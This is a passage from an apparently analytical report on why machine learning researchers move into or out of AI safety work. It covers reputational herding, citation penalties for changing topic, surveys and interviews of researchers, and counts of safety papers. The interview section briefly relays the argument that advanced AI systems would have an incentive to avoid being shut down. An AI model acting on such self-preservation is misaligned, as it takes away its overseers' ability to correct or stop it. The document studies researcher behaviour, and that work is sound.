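The herding models involve a single choice, so they cannot directly explain why someone would later reverse it. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who keeps adjusting her investments as new information arrives while others judge how well she learns. At first, she exaggerates her own information to look like a fast learner. Eventually she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments even when new information justifies it. Both results come purely from others learning about her competence, not from her attitude to risk.

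The same wish to look able can give researchers a reason to exaggerate changes of opinion early in their careers and suppress them later. In a simple example, two researchers start out equally unsure about the value of a field and receive new evidence every year, but the abler one's evidence is four times as precise. Measured in units of their initial uncertainty, her opinion typically shifts by 0.89 in the first year, compared with 0.71 for the other researcher. In the second year, she shifts by only 0.30, because she is already fairly close to the truth, while the other researcher shifts by 0.41. A large early change is therefore a sign of ability, while a large later one is a sign that the earlier opinion was poorly founded.

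In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a young researcher whose evidence goes against the majority has a reason to hide her disagreement, while in Prendergast and Stole's she has a reason to overstate it. This is partly because observers in the first model compare her judgement with someone else's on the same question, while those in the second follow changes in her own. Both pressures could affect the same group of people. Fewer young researchers would then enter a niche than the evidence warrants, but those who did would commit heavily and sound more certain than they were.

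This makes it harder to move back. A researcher who announced at 24 that safety was the only work worth doing may come to think at 34 that the problem is easier than she feared. If she returns to capabilities work, she has to reverse a position that she overstated, and colleagues may conclude that her original judgement was poor. She might therefore stay in safety work for several years after she stopped believing in it. Long service in a niche is thus weaker evidence of conviction than it appears. The same applies to a senior capabilities researcher who has become worried about AI after years of telling people that the worries were silly.

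Moving between safety and capabilities work harms a researcher's reputation in this way only if others see the move as a change of judgement. A researcher who leaves safety work because a company doubled her pay, or because her employer closed her team, gives colleagues little reason to think she misjudged the field. The line between the two kinds of work is also blurred, so she can avoid admitting an error by describing the new work as a continuation of the old.

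Moving back with others should also be easier than moving back alone. If a whole group entered the niche and it disappointed them, each member was wrong along with the others, which in the example leaves them with a reputation of 0.46 instead of the 0.13 they would have if they had been wrong alone. When public news changes many people's minds at once, each of them has an excuse to leave. If reputation keeps people where they are, moves back should come in clusters, and the public record of moves can help test this.

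### Whether age or reputation makes people follow the crowd

Most of the evidence on herding comes from finance, where choices are recorded and results arrive quickly. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, compared older and younger analysts who predict companies' earnings. Older analysts deviated more from the consensus, tended to publish before younger ones, and revised their forecasts less often. The first two findings support the idea that people with uncertain reputations follow others, and they count against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that the young exaggerate their own information. The third fits their prediction that the old are stubborn, although an analyst whose first forecast was better would also have less need to revise it.

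Fund managers show a similar pattern. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that keeping the job depended more on performance for younger managers than for older ones. Younger managers also took less unsystematic risk, meaning bets that can make a fund do much better or worse than the market as a whole. However, Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak of the technology bubble, younger managers held more technology stocks than older managers, relative to the benchmark for their style of fund, and that only younger managers chased trends. Greenwood and Nagel interpret age as a measure of experience, so the younger managers may have followed the trend because they believed in it and not to protect their reputations.

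Age is a poor proxy for reputation because older analysts and managers, who have longer records and usually better reputations, are also the ones who have kept their jobs. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a more recent study of stock analysts, isolates the effect of reputation by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. Unlike earlier research, its model predicts that a high reputation reduces herding, both because it makes people more confident in their private information and because it protects them if things turn out badly. Like Scharfstein and Stein's, the model also predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information. The overall results were consistent with the model.

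*Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025) helps explain when having more reputation to lose makes a well-known person more cautious and when it doesn't. In its model, an expert chooses between a risky project and a safe one that reveals nothing about her ability. If successes and failures are equally visible and the value of her career rises linearly with her reputation, career concerns don't affect her caution, because a bet leaves her reputation unchanged on average, as Holmström showed. If each further gain in reputation is worth less than the last, she avoids the risk, and if each is worth more, she seeks it out.

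A hiring bar has both effects. Using the numbers from the first example, suppose a laboratory hires anyone it believes has at least a 0.6 probability of being able. A researcher at 0.5 won't get the job by playing safe, but a risky project has a 65% chance of raising her to 0.62. A researcher at 0.7 already qualifies, and the same project would give her a 29% chance of falling to 0.48 and losing the offer, so she should avoid it. Here the researcher with the better reputation is more cautious. But a researcher far above the bar would still qualify after a failure, and would behave more like the award-winning analysts. Boldness may not consistently rise or fall with reputation.

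Lukyanov's paper also claims that the same curvature determines whether caution increases with reputation. This is doubtful, because when observers are nearly certain that a researcher is able, one more result barely changes their minds. Even a researcher who dislikes risk then has little to fear from it.

The paper also considers failed studies that go unpublished. A researcher who tests an idea, finds nothing and shelves the study gets no credit for having done it competently. Under a Registered Report, a journal agrees to publish a study before the results are in, so a null result stays on the researcher's record. In the simplest version of the model, making failures more likely to stay on the record increases the benefit of risky work in proportion to the researcher's reputation. Lukyanov predicts that after such a reform the best-known researchers would take on more risky projects and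 a smaller share of those projects would succeed. Nobody has yet tested these predictions. If they are right, a niche that publishes its failed ideas should find it easier to attract established researchers.

A good reputation also brings readers. In *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers*, Petersen, Fortunato and colleagues (2014) studied 83,693 articles by 450 scientists (300 physicists, 100 cell biologists and 50 mathematicians), most of whom were chosen because they were highly cited or prolific. They modelled an article's new citations in a year as the product of three effects, which depend on the citations the article already had, its age and its author's total citations.

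Among articles that still had few citations, a tenfold increase in the author's total citations was associated with a citation rate about 66% higher. A new paper by a physicist with 10,000 citations would therefore be expected to gain citations almost three times as fast as an otherwise similar paper by a physicist with 100. The corresponding increase was about 82% for the top cell biologists and 38% for the mathematicians. Among highly cited articles, the author's reputation made almost no difference.

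Petersen and colleagues could not measure quality directly, so some of the effect may reflect better papers by better scientists. They also regard their estimates as an upper limit, because they studied leading scientists. The results suggest that an established researcher's first papers in a niche would probably get attention that a student's would not, provided that readers there recognise her name. Most of the papers' later citations would still depend on their merits.

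### Predictions about individual researchers

| Researcher | Prediction | Basis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career, little known | Enters a niche mainly after respected people have entered it | Scharfstein and Stein; Hong and colleagues | Unknown newcomers are often the first to enter |
| Early career, any reputation | Commits heavily to whichever side she chooses and overstates her certainty | Prendergast and Stole | Newcomers divide their time between both kinds of work and hedge their claims |
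| Late career, any reputation | Rarely moves back, or presents the move as a continuation | Prendergast and Stole | Senior researchers openly reverse themselves as often as junior ones |
| Any career stage, little known | Moves back with colleagues or after public news | Scharfstein and Stein | Little-known researchers mostly move back alone, at scattered times |
| Just above a hiring or promotion bar | Avoids a niche where a failure could cost her the position | Lukyanov | Researchers just above the bar enter niches as often as those just below it |
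| Any career stage, high reputation | Is more willing to enter a niche alone | *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* | Award winners stay in the mainstream more than runners-up do |
| Late career, high reputation | Gets early citations for her first papers in a niche | Petersen and colleagues | Her first papers there gain citations no faster than a newcomer's |

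## What changing topic costs a scientist

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers pivot, or move away from the topics of their earlier work, the less likely their new work is to be highly cited. They measured the size of this loss, which the models of fields and of personal ability leave open, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. These data cover science and technology as a whole, so applying the results to capabilities and safety work is again an interpretation.

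### Measuring the distance

Hill and colleagues compare the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author's papers cited over the previous three years. Counting the references to each journal gives one list of numbers for the new paper, R_new, and another for the earlier papers, R_old. The size of the pivot is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

pivot = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_old‖)

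The pivot is 0 if a researcher's new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as her earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of them. If she used to cite journals A and B equally and her new paper cites A and C equally, the pivot is 0.5. For patents, the method uses the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

Three COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had isolated viruses from bats and studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18. One who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51, and one who had modelled the geography of crime scored 0.95.

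The measure works poorly for computer science because the databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who used to cite papers from NeurIPS 2018 and now cites papers from NeurIPS 2021 can appear to have moved a long way without changing topic.

### The size of the penalty

The main outcome is whether a paper is a "hit", meaning it ranks in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. In a linear fit to papers from 2010, the chance of a hit falls from 9.1% for a paper with no pivot to 2.2% for one with a full pivot. Papers with the smallest pivots also receive about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest receive about 55% fewer.

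Large pivots are also harder to publish. Of 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only two-thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished ones as failures lowers the hit rate for the largest pivots by a further third. (Hill and colleagues write two-thirds, which appears to be a slip.)

The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it has grown over time in 88% of fields. Three of the ten exceptions are small computing fields, including distributed computing and computer hardware, and the problem with conference proceedings may explain these three. The larger computer science fields show the usual penalty.

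One might expect young researchers to pay less for a pivot because they have less invested in a topic. Across all the papers of 2010, the penalty does grow with the number of years since an author's first paper, but only slightly. Each extra year adds about 1.6% of the starting penalty. Hill and colleagues then compared each researcher's papers with one another, using only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. In this comparison, a full pivot lowered the chance of a hit by

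- 5.0 percentage points in the first three years of a career
- 3.7 points in years four to nine
- 3.1 points from year ten onwards

The order is now reversed, although the gap between the youngest and oldest groups is small enough that it could be chance. Neither comparison supports the idea that changing topic early does much less harm. But someone who publishes five papers in the first three years of a career is unusually productive, and the study leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers in total. It therefore doesn't cover a doctoral student who changes topic after one paper.

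### Whether the move causes the loss

Among papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who published repeatedly in the same places, a full pivot was associated with a hit rate 7.5 percentage points lower. The difference fell to 4.1 points when Hill and colleagues compared only papers by the same person. Nearly half of the raw penalty therefore reflects differences between people who pivot and people who don't.

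They also compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, to see how much of the penalty was due to reputation. The penalty fell by about a quarter, to 3.1 points. It should have vanished if papers on a new topic did badly only because readers of an unfamiliar journal had never heard of the author. Being unknown to new readers therefore seems to be a minor part of the penalty, though one journal can have several audiences. This fits with Petersen and colleagues' finding that an author's reputation helps a paper mostly while it has few citations.

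Comparing the same researcher before and after a change of topic can also mislead, because she may change topic when her ideas are running out. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed people off a topic, and chose retractions. They followed researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers but had not written it, and compared them with a group who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once pivoted by 0.037 more than the comparison group on the scale from 0 to 1, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

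Dividing the second number by the first implies that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 19 points. That is too large to take literally, since it is more than twice the raw penalty and almost four times the average hit rate. The division is valid only if retractions reduce citations solely by making people change topic, but a retraction can also ruin a half-finished project or make the researcher's remaining work on the subject less interesting to others. A smaller test with 843 researchers who had relied on psychology findings that later failed to replicate gives an impossible drop of 112 points, with a very wide margin of error. These tests make it more likely that changing topic does some harm, but they don't reliably measure how much.

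They also concern people whose old topic had become less attractive. A capabilities researcher who moves to safety work because she is worried about AI leaves a topic that is doing well for one she finds more important.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 is a closer match for that kind of move, because it drew researchers towards a new and urgent subject. It affected all of science at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Hill and colleagues therefore compared people who worked on COVID-19 with similar people who did not, and compared each researcher's COVID-19 papers with the same researcher's other papers from 2020. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so they judged each paper by how often its journal had published hit papers in the past.

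The penalty also appeared among COVID-19 papers, but in fewer fields. Larger pivots were associated with weaker journals in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers that year. Newcomers may do better when a topic is new to everyone, which would be encouraging for people entering a young field such as AI safety. But fields with as few as 20 papers were counted, so some of the difference may be noise.

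In over 80% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 had longer careers and more successful earlier work than other researchers. They also worked in larger teams, with 1.5 more co-authors than usual for their field. Larger teams and new collaborators were associated with better results, but the penalty for changing topic remained in both large and small teams.

Surveys suggest that many researchers were willing to change topic and that their output did not suffer. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, 23% of about 800 respondents had switched to pandemic-related research. In *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, about a third of respondents had worked on COVID-19 in 2020, and they reported almost no change in their numbers of publications, submissions and new projects. If those reports are accurate, changing topic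 hurt how well researchers' work was received but not how much they produced.

### Citations, jobs and later benefits

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, reviewed an earlier version of the study. Its *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises the data and the breadth of the method but says the study pays too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. It also raises concerns that the rewards may arrive at a different time, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that journals may be a worse guide to topics than fields are.

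The published version includes tests relevant to most of these points. The penalty remains when the references are sorted into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. It is also similar for citations counted over two, five or ten years, so it is not just a delay in finding readers. Patents in areas unfamiliar to their inventors also receive fewer citations and have a lower stock market value, so changes in journals' preferences cannot be the whole explanation.

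The objection about benefits is harder to answer, because the study judges each paper separately. A researcher's first paper on a new topic may do badly and still lead to a much better fifth paper. The three-year window matters here too. Suppose, for illustration, that she writes two papers a year, that her old and new topics have no journals in common, and that she moves completely:

| Time since the move | Earlier papers in the window | Pivot size of the next paper |
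|---|---|---|
| None | 6 old | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 4 old, 2 new | 0.55 |
| 2 years | 2 old, 4 new | 0.11 |
| 3 years | 6 new | 0 |

Three years after moving, she scores the same on this measure as someone who has never moved. If the penalty depended only on pivot size, it would be temporary, and the benefits of a long career in the new field could easily outweigh it. But Hill and colleagues also find a penalty when they compare each paper with all of its author's earlier work, so some of it may last longer. They do not follow people who moved once and stayed.

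The study also contains no data on hiring, pay or promotion, so changing topic could harm a career less or more than the loss of citations indicates. University committees care about citations, but a researcher who enters a field that is short of staff could lose citations and still find a better job. Someone who changed topic, failed to publish and left research, however, would hardly appear in the data.

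### Who moves into artificial intelligence

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked moves within computer science using 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. They assigned each author to AI, systems (such as networks, databases and security) or theory, based on most of the author's papers that year, and counted a move whenever the field changed from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8% were into AI, and AI gained more people than it lost in every year.

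This method can count researchers as moving between fields when they work in both. Someone who works on the security of AI systems might publish mostly in AI one year, mostly in systems the next, and then mostly in AI again, which would count as two moves. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many people changed direction permanently, and Lu and colleagues do not report how many of those who entered AI later left it.

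They then used 3.7 million yearly observations to estimate who was most likely to move into AI. The regression includes academic age (years since a researcher's first paper), prior status (average publication rank in earlier years), time in the current field, publications that year and any gap in publishing. It allows the effects of academic age and prior status to rise and then fall.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the typical mover is in mid-career and moderately established, because the probability of moving peaks at an age of 31.8 and at the 82nd percentile of status. But they count age from a researcher's first paper, and almost 32 years after that, most researchers are well past mid-career. The estimate also holds constant the time spent in the current field, where each additional active year lowers the odds of moving by about 18%. A researcher with a long career but average time in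 her current field has often moved before, so the late peak may partly reflect habitual movers.

When Lu and colleagues measure status by publications, the odds of moving into AI peak at the 82nd percentile but barely decline above it. Calculated from the coefficients, the odds are about 56% higher at the 82nd percentile than at the bottom, and only 2% lower at the top than at the 82nd. When they measure status by citations, the peak lies beyond the 100th percentile, so the odds rise throughout the range. It is therefore safer to conclude only that established researchers are more likely to move into AI than little-known ones.

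This result does not necessarily contradict the prediction that people with little reputation are the most likely to follow the crowd. A student who chooses AI for her first paper doesn't count as a mover, because she has no earlier field to leave, so young researchers could be joining AI in large numbers without affecting the result. The regression also explains only about 4% of the variation by the usual measure for such models, so whether a particular person moves depends mostly on factors outside the model.

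A more basic limitation is that capabilities and safety work both fall under AI, so the study does not capture moves between them. It measures the attraction of a large and successful field, which is more like the pull of capabilities work than the decision to enter a niche such as safety.

### How often scientists go back

Few studies of topic changes count returns to an earlier topic separately. *Quantifying Patterns of Research-Interest Evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) used physicists' publication records and found that large changes of interest are exponentially rarer than small ones. Scientists tended to choose subjects close to their current ones, and were more likely to return to a subject they had studied recently than to one they had left long ago. If this holds for machine learning, researchers who leave capabilities work become less likely to return to it with each year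 away.

*Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) measures how often transport researchers return to their earlier topics. Choi used the titles and abstracts of 120,323 papers to place researchers on a two-dimensional map, where similar work lies close together. He divided each career into five-year periods and found the researcher's average position in each, giving more weight to highly cited papers. He then compared the total length of the researcher's path with the straight-line distance from its start to its end. Researchers with short paths are stayers. Among those with long paths, drifters move in a fairly straight line, returners wander but end up near where they started, and switchers wander and end up somewhere else.

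| Class | Share of researchers | Median path | Median distance from start to end | Median career | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayer | 53.3% | 6.2 | 3.3 | 15 years | 557 |
| Drifter | 21.1% | 32.1 | 26.9 | 20 years | 530 |
| Returner | 18.5% | 28.9 | 6.9 | 25 years | 642 |
| Switcher | 7.2% | 72.2 | 23.7 | 25 years | 620 |

These figures cover the 3,537 researchers who published in at least three of the periods. Of the 1,651 who moved a long way, 40% ended up close to where they began. Returners and switchers had similar citation counts, so going back does not appear to have been better or worse than settling elsewhere. Both groups had more citations than stayers, but their careers were also longer, which gave them more time to collect citations.

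One of Choi's examples, Hani Mahmassani, studied how traffic spreads through a road network. Around 1990 he joined a wave of research on giving drivers live information, but by 1995 he had returned to his old subject, and he stayed with it for the next thirty years. Gary Davis moved from motorway traffic to the statistics of road accidents and did not go back.

The 40% is not a reliable estimate of how often scientists in general return. Choi excluded 5,052 researchers with only two periods, because two points cannot show a return. The sample is therefore limited to people who lasted at least ten years in transport journals, and would miss anyone who left for machine learning and stayed there. The boundary between a long and a short path is also Choi's own choice, and reducing the text data to two dimensions can distort distances. Still, the study shows that in at least one applied field,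 researchers return often enough that a first move cannot be assumed to be final.

### The distance between capabilities and safety

The loss to a capabilities researcher who moves to safety work depends on how far apart the two fields are. Hill and colleagues found that when researchers move to a new broad field, such as from physics to biology, their papers have an average pivot of about 0.7, compared with about 0.5 otherwise. They estimate that this lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%. A move to safety work usually stays within computer science, and often within the same conferences and methods, so it should raise the pivot by less. If the pivot rose from 0.5 to 0.6, for example, the chance of a hit would fall from 5.6% to 4.9%, based on the line fitted to papers from 2010.

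The distance also varies a great deal within safety work. A researcher who has trained chatbots with human feedback and then uses the same method to make them more honest stays close to her earlier work. One who gives up experiments to write theoretical posts for the Alignment Forum changes both her methods and her audience, and databases of journal articles may not record her new work. Her loss of measurable citations could be much larger than any average suggests.

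The topics are just as close for a researcher returning to capabilities, so that move, which *Research Waves* rules out, should also carry a fairly small penalty. Time away adds a further penalty that the distance between topics does not capture, because the methods for training large models change quickly. An interpretability researcher who works with current models every day would keep up with many of those changes, while a theorist might not. Hill and colleagues' main measure cannot separate these cases. It counts a return to capabilities after three years in safety work as a pivot of the same size as a first attempt, even though the researcher has done that kind of work before.

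If researchers lose little by moving in either direction, that loss cannot explain much about who stays in safety work. Those who could easily return to their previous topic but don't are more likely to be staying for other reasons, such as conviction, good jobs in safety, or reluctance to admit a mistake. The later jobs of safety fellows can show more directly than citations whether people do return.

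## How machine learning researchers regard safety work

A researcher who changes topic can expect to lose some citations, but she may care more about what her colleagues think of the new topic. In surveys since 2019, a clear majority of machine learning researchers have wanted safety research to be a higher priority, but far fewer have been willing to do it themselves.

### Support for safety in surveys

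*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. Of those who answered the question on safety research, 47% wanted it to have a higher priority, 41% thought its priority was about right and 11% wanted it lower. Half of respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself, was unlikely to be correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be correct.

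*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey conducted three years later of authors from the same two conferences. Of the 3,030 people emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. This time 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority. Only 3% had never heard of AI safety, while 15% called themselves very familiar with it, a category meant for people who had worked on it.

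Some of the rise from 47% to 68% may come from a changed definition. The 2016 survey described safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risk. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Training chatbots with human feedback clearly fits the second description but only arguably the first. A researcher who wanted more reliable products and had no interest in catastrophic risk could easily have said yes in 2019.

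A later survey suggests that the new definition was only part of the explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety. Respondents broadly agreed that research aimed at minimising the risks of AI, a phrase close to the 2016 wording, should have a higher priority. The news site DailyAI put the share who agreed at about 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists another round in 2024, whose results had not come out when the FAQ was published.

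People who care about safety may also be more likely to answer such surveys. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying signs of bias overall, although respondents had somewhat weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a more recent survey with more direct questions about safety work, though they differ too much from the earlier ones to extend the trend. In this survey, 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.2. All three groups averaged between 1.86 and 2.29 on whether safety work wastes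 time. Many people who think safety researchers exaggerate the danger therefore still seem to consider their work worth doing.

None of these surveys asked researchers how they would judge a job applicant who had spent three years on alignment, or whether they would do such work themselves. Researchers may want more safety research but prefer that others do it.

### Ninety-seven interviews in 2022

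In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out, an interviewer questioned 97 machine learning researchers about the risks of advanced AI. The project picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 38, and the median interviewee had started a doctorate six years earlier. The sample therefore fairly closely resembles the early-career researchers who face the choice between capabilities and safety work.

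The results come from tags that one person other than the interviewer attached to most of the transcripts. The tagging was not blind, and the interviewer corrected it only occasionally. The interviewer also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested or frustrated, so the percentages are rough.

Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment. The interviewer put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so a good number did both. The second argument also persuaded 55 people.

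Those who disagreed with the first argument often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Another 17 people considered deliberate misuse of AI a bigger problem than misaligned systems.

Fifty-five people gave some kind of answer about whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested but attached conditions, and 30 said no at some point. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need more knowledge of the problem, a more specific research question, or some incentive to work on it. Those who said no tended to have other interests and skills and did not regard the problem as theirs. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in existing systems first.

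Researchers who accepted the arguments were hardly more willing to work on alignment than those who did not. Among the 50 people who gave a view on both the alignment argument and working on the problem, 68% of those who found the argument valid said no to working on it, compared with 69% of those who did not. The second group contains only about 13 people, because the interviewer often did not ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment. The sceptics who did answer were probably more open to it than most, so the comparison would understate the effect of being convinced.

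Expressing interest did not lead to action either. When the project wrote to 86 of the interviewees about five months later, 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 people (15%) said it had caused them to do something new at work. None of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, although 11 of the 13 people who had expressed interest replied. If those 11 had acted as often as the people who said they were not interested, about three of them would have reported new actions.

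Among the researchers interviewed, those who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have stronger citation records. These patterns come from a search through many correlations, so some may be due to chance, but they count against the idea that only marginal researchers took the arguments seriously. Citation records showed no clear relationship with willingness to work on alignment. The interviews therefore give little support to the prediction that well-regarded researchers are more willing to enter a niche, even though many of them found its arguments convincing.

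The interviewer asked some people what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes to AI, and 18 of the 41 who answered wanted colleagues to care more about safety or ethics. If many researchers privately cared about safety but believed that their colleagues didn't, each would have had a reason to keep quiet, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding. The evidence for this is thin, because a single tag covered answers about safety and answers about ethics, and the interviewer did not ask everyone the question.

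### Counting safety papers

Published papers are a better guide to what researchers do. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: four in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three in AI ethics. The paper aims to criticise safety research for neglecting harm to Black communities, but it also measures the field's growth in detail.

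| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The conferences almost tripled in size over the period. If safety had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025. That year, safety papers overtook AI ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

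Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the papers in two stages. First, a model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed the model to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because the second stage could remove a wrongly included paper but could not recover a wrongly excluded one. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. In the second stage, a related model with longer instructions classified safety as a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal of each candidate. Removing the papers in which safety was a side note left 2,182.

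To check the results, they ran a model from a different company on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage, but only 85% of the time on which to confirm at the second. Since most candidates pass the second stage, two models would agree on about 72% of papers by chance. The Cohen's kappa was therefore 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the paper's authors then judged the disagreements and agreed with the original model in 29 of the 34 cases from the second stage. This supports the original model's decisions in those cases, but it would not reveal papers that both models got wrong.

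The size of the increase depends heavily on the second stage. Silva and Oduro argue that the trend is real because the share of candidate papers ran about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the share of confirmed papers in every year. Both shares did rise by a similar number of percentage points, but confirmed papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, about thirteenfold, while candidate papers grew from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, about fourfold. The claim that safety work grew quickly is therefore much more secure than any particular multiple.

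The definition of safety matters even more. Silva and Oduro use a narrow one, centred on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. *Mind the Gap!* used a broader one that included robustness and explainability in general. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* labelled as safety and that also appear in the new count, only 27% met the narrow definition. Most of the others counted as reliability or general machine learning.

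The narrow definition also makes the count sensitive to changes in technology, because it classes papers on fooling chatbots as safety but papers on fooling image classifiers as reliability. A researcher who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would therefore count as a newcomer to safety research, even though her speciality had not changed. Attacks on models and defences against them make up a quarter of the safety papers, so such shifts could explain a substantial part of the growth.

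### Newcomers, converts and new labels

The extra safety papers could come from at least three kinds of researcher: those who choose safety as their first topic, those who move to it from other work, and those who describe much the same work in new terms. Only the first two groups add to the number of people doing safety work, and even their arrival doesn't prove that its standing has risen, because reviewers may be accepting the same proportion of a larger number of submissions.

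Neither count can separate these groups, because neither includes the authors' earlier work on other subjects. The pivot measure that Hill and colleagues used could help. A newcomer would have no earlier papers, a convert's first safety paper would be far from her previous work, and a relabeller's would be close to it. Of the 20,690 people in the *Mind the Gap!* collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% had only one paper there. Many of them may be students starting a career in safety, but others probably went back to their usual work.

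The topics of the papers show which parts of safety research grew. These figures convert Silva and Oduro's percentages into approximate numbers of papers:

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and related work | 19 | 417 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and risk evaluation | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 6 | 8 |

Agent foundations, which resembles the work that made alignment look odd to mainstream researchers, has hardly grown at these conferences. Almost all of the growth is in experiments on trained models, which use methods reviewers already know. Silva and Oduro also found only 28 papers in six years on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these topics concern some of the dangers that safety researchers warn about most. Much of this work appears in preprints, company reports and workshops,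 which the count excludes. Still, a doctoral student who wants to publish at the main conferences can do so much more easily in some areas of safety than in others.

The timing also suggests that a change of opinion was not the main cause of the growth in safety papers. The share of researchers who wanted safety to have a higher priority barely changed, from 68% in 2019 to about 70% in 2023. Yet the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and then more than doubled in a year.

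One explanation for the growth in safety work is that researchers were waiting for others to go first, as in the herding models, and the events of 2023 reassured them. A simpler explanation is that they now had something to study. Some interviewees in 2022 had wanted a specific research question or an example of the risk in an existing system, and widely available chatbots provided both. The growth is concentrated in experiments on language models, which fits the second explanation well, though both could be true.

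When the safety label brings benefits, it becomes attractive to present improvements in capability as advances in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Scores on the conversation test MT-Bench tracked models' general ability and had a correlation of about 80% with the computing power used to train them. Ren and colleagues want the creators of new safety tests to publish these correlations so that readers can distinguish advances in safety from improvements in capability.

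Researchers have room to relabel their work as safety research, but this doesn't show how many do it or why. A capabilities researcher might call her work safety research to attract a student or a grant, or because she believes that a more accurate model is a safer one. If the label does attract students and money, relabelling is a sign that safety's standing has risen, at least among students and funders, since researchers had little reason to use the label when it put most academics off.

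According to Transformer, leaders of AI companies warn that the models they are building could be catastrophic, then reassure the public by pointing to their safety research. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims there about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. At such a company, a researcher could benefit from doing safety work in general but still suffer for an alarming result.

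### Students, advisers and critics

Krueger recalls that most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently, although almost half of the researchers in the 2016 survey wanted more safety research. The two accounts probably differ because the survey's definition of safety covered interpretability and formal verification as well as existential risk, while Krueger was describing attitudes to alignment and to the community concerned with existential risk. The 2022 interviews also suggest this explanation, since far more people had heard of safety than of alignment. A student in 2016 could probably have worked on making systems more reliable without embarrassment, but might have hesitated to tell a supervisor that she was worried about human extinction.

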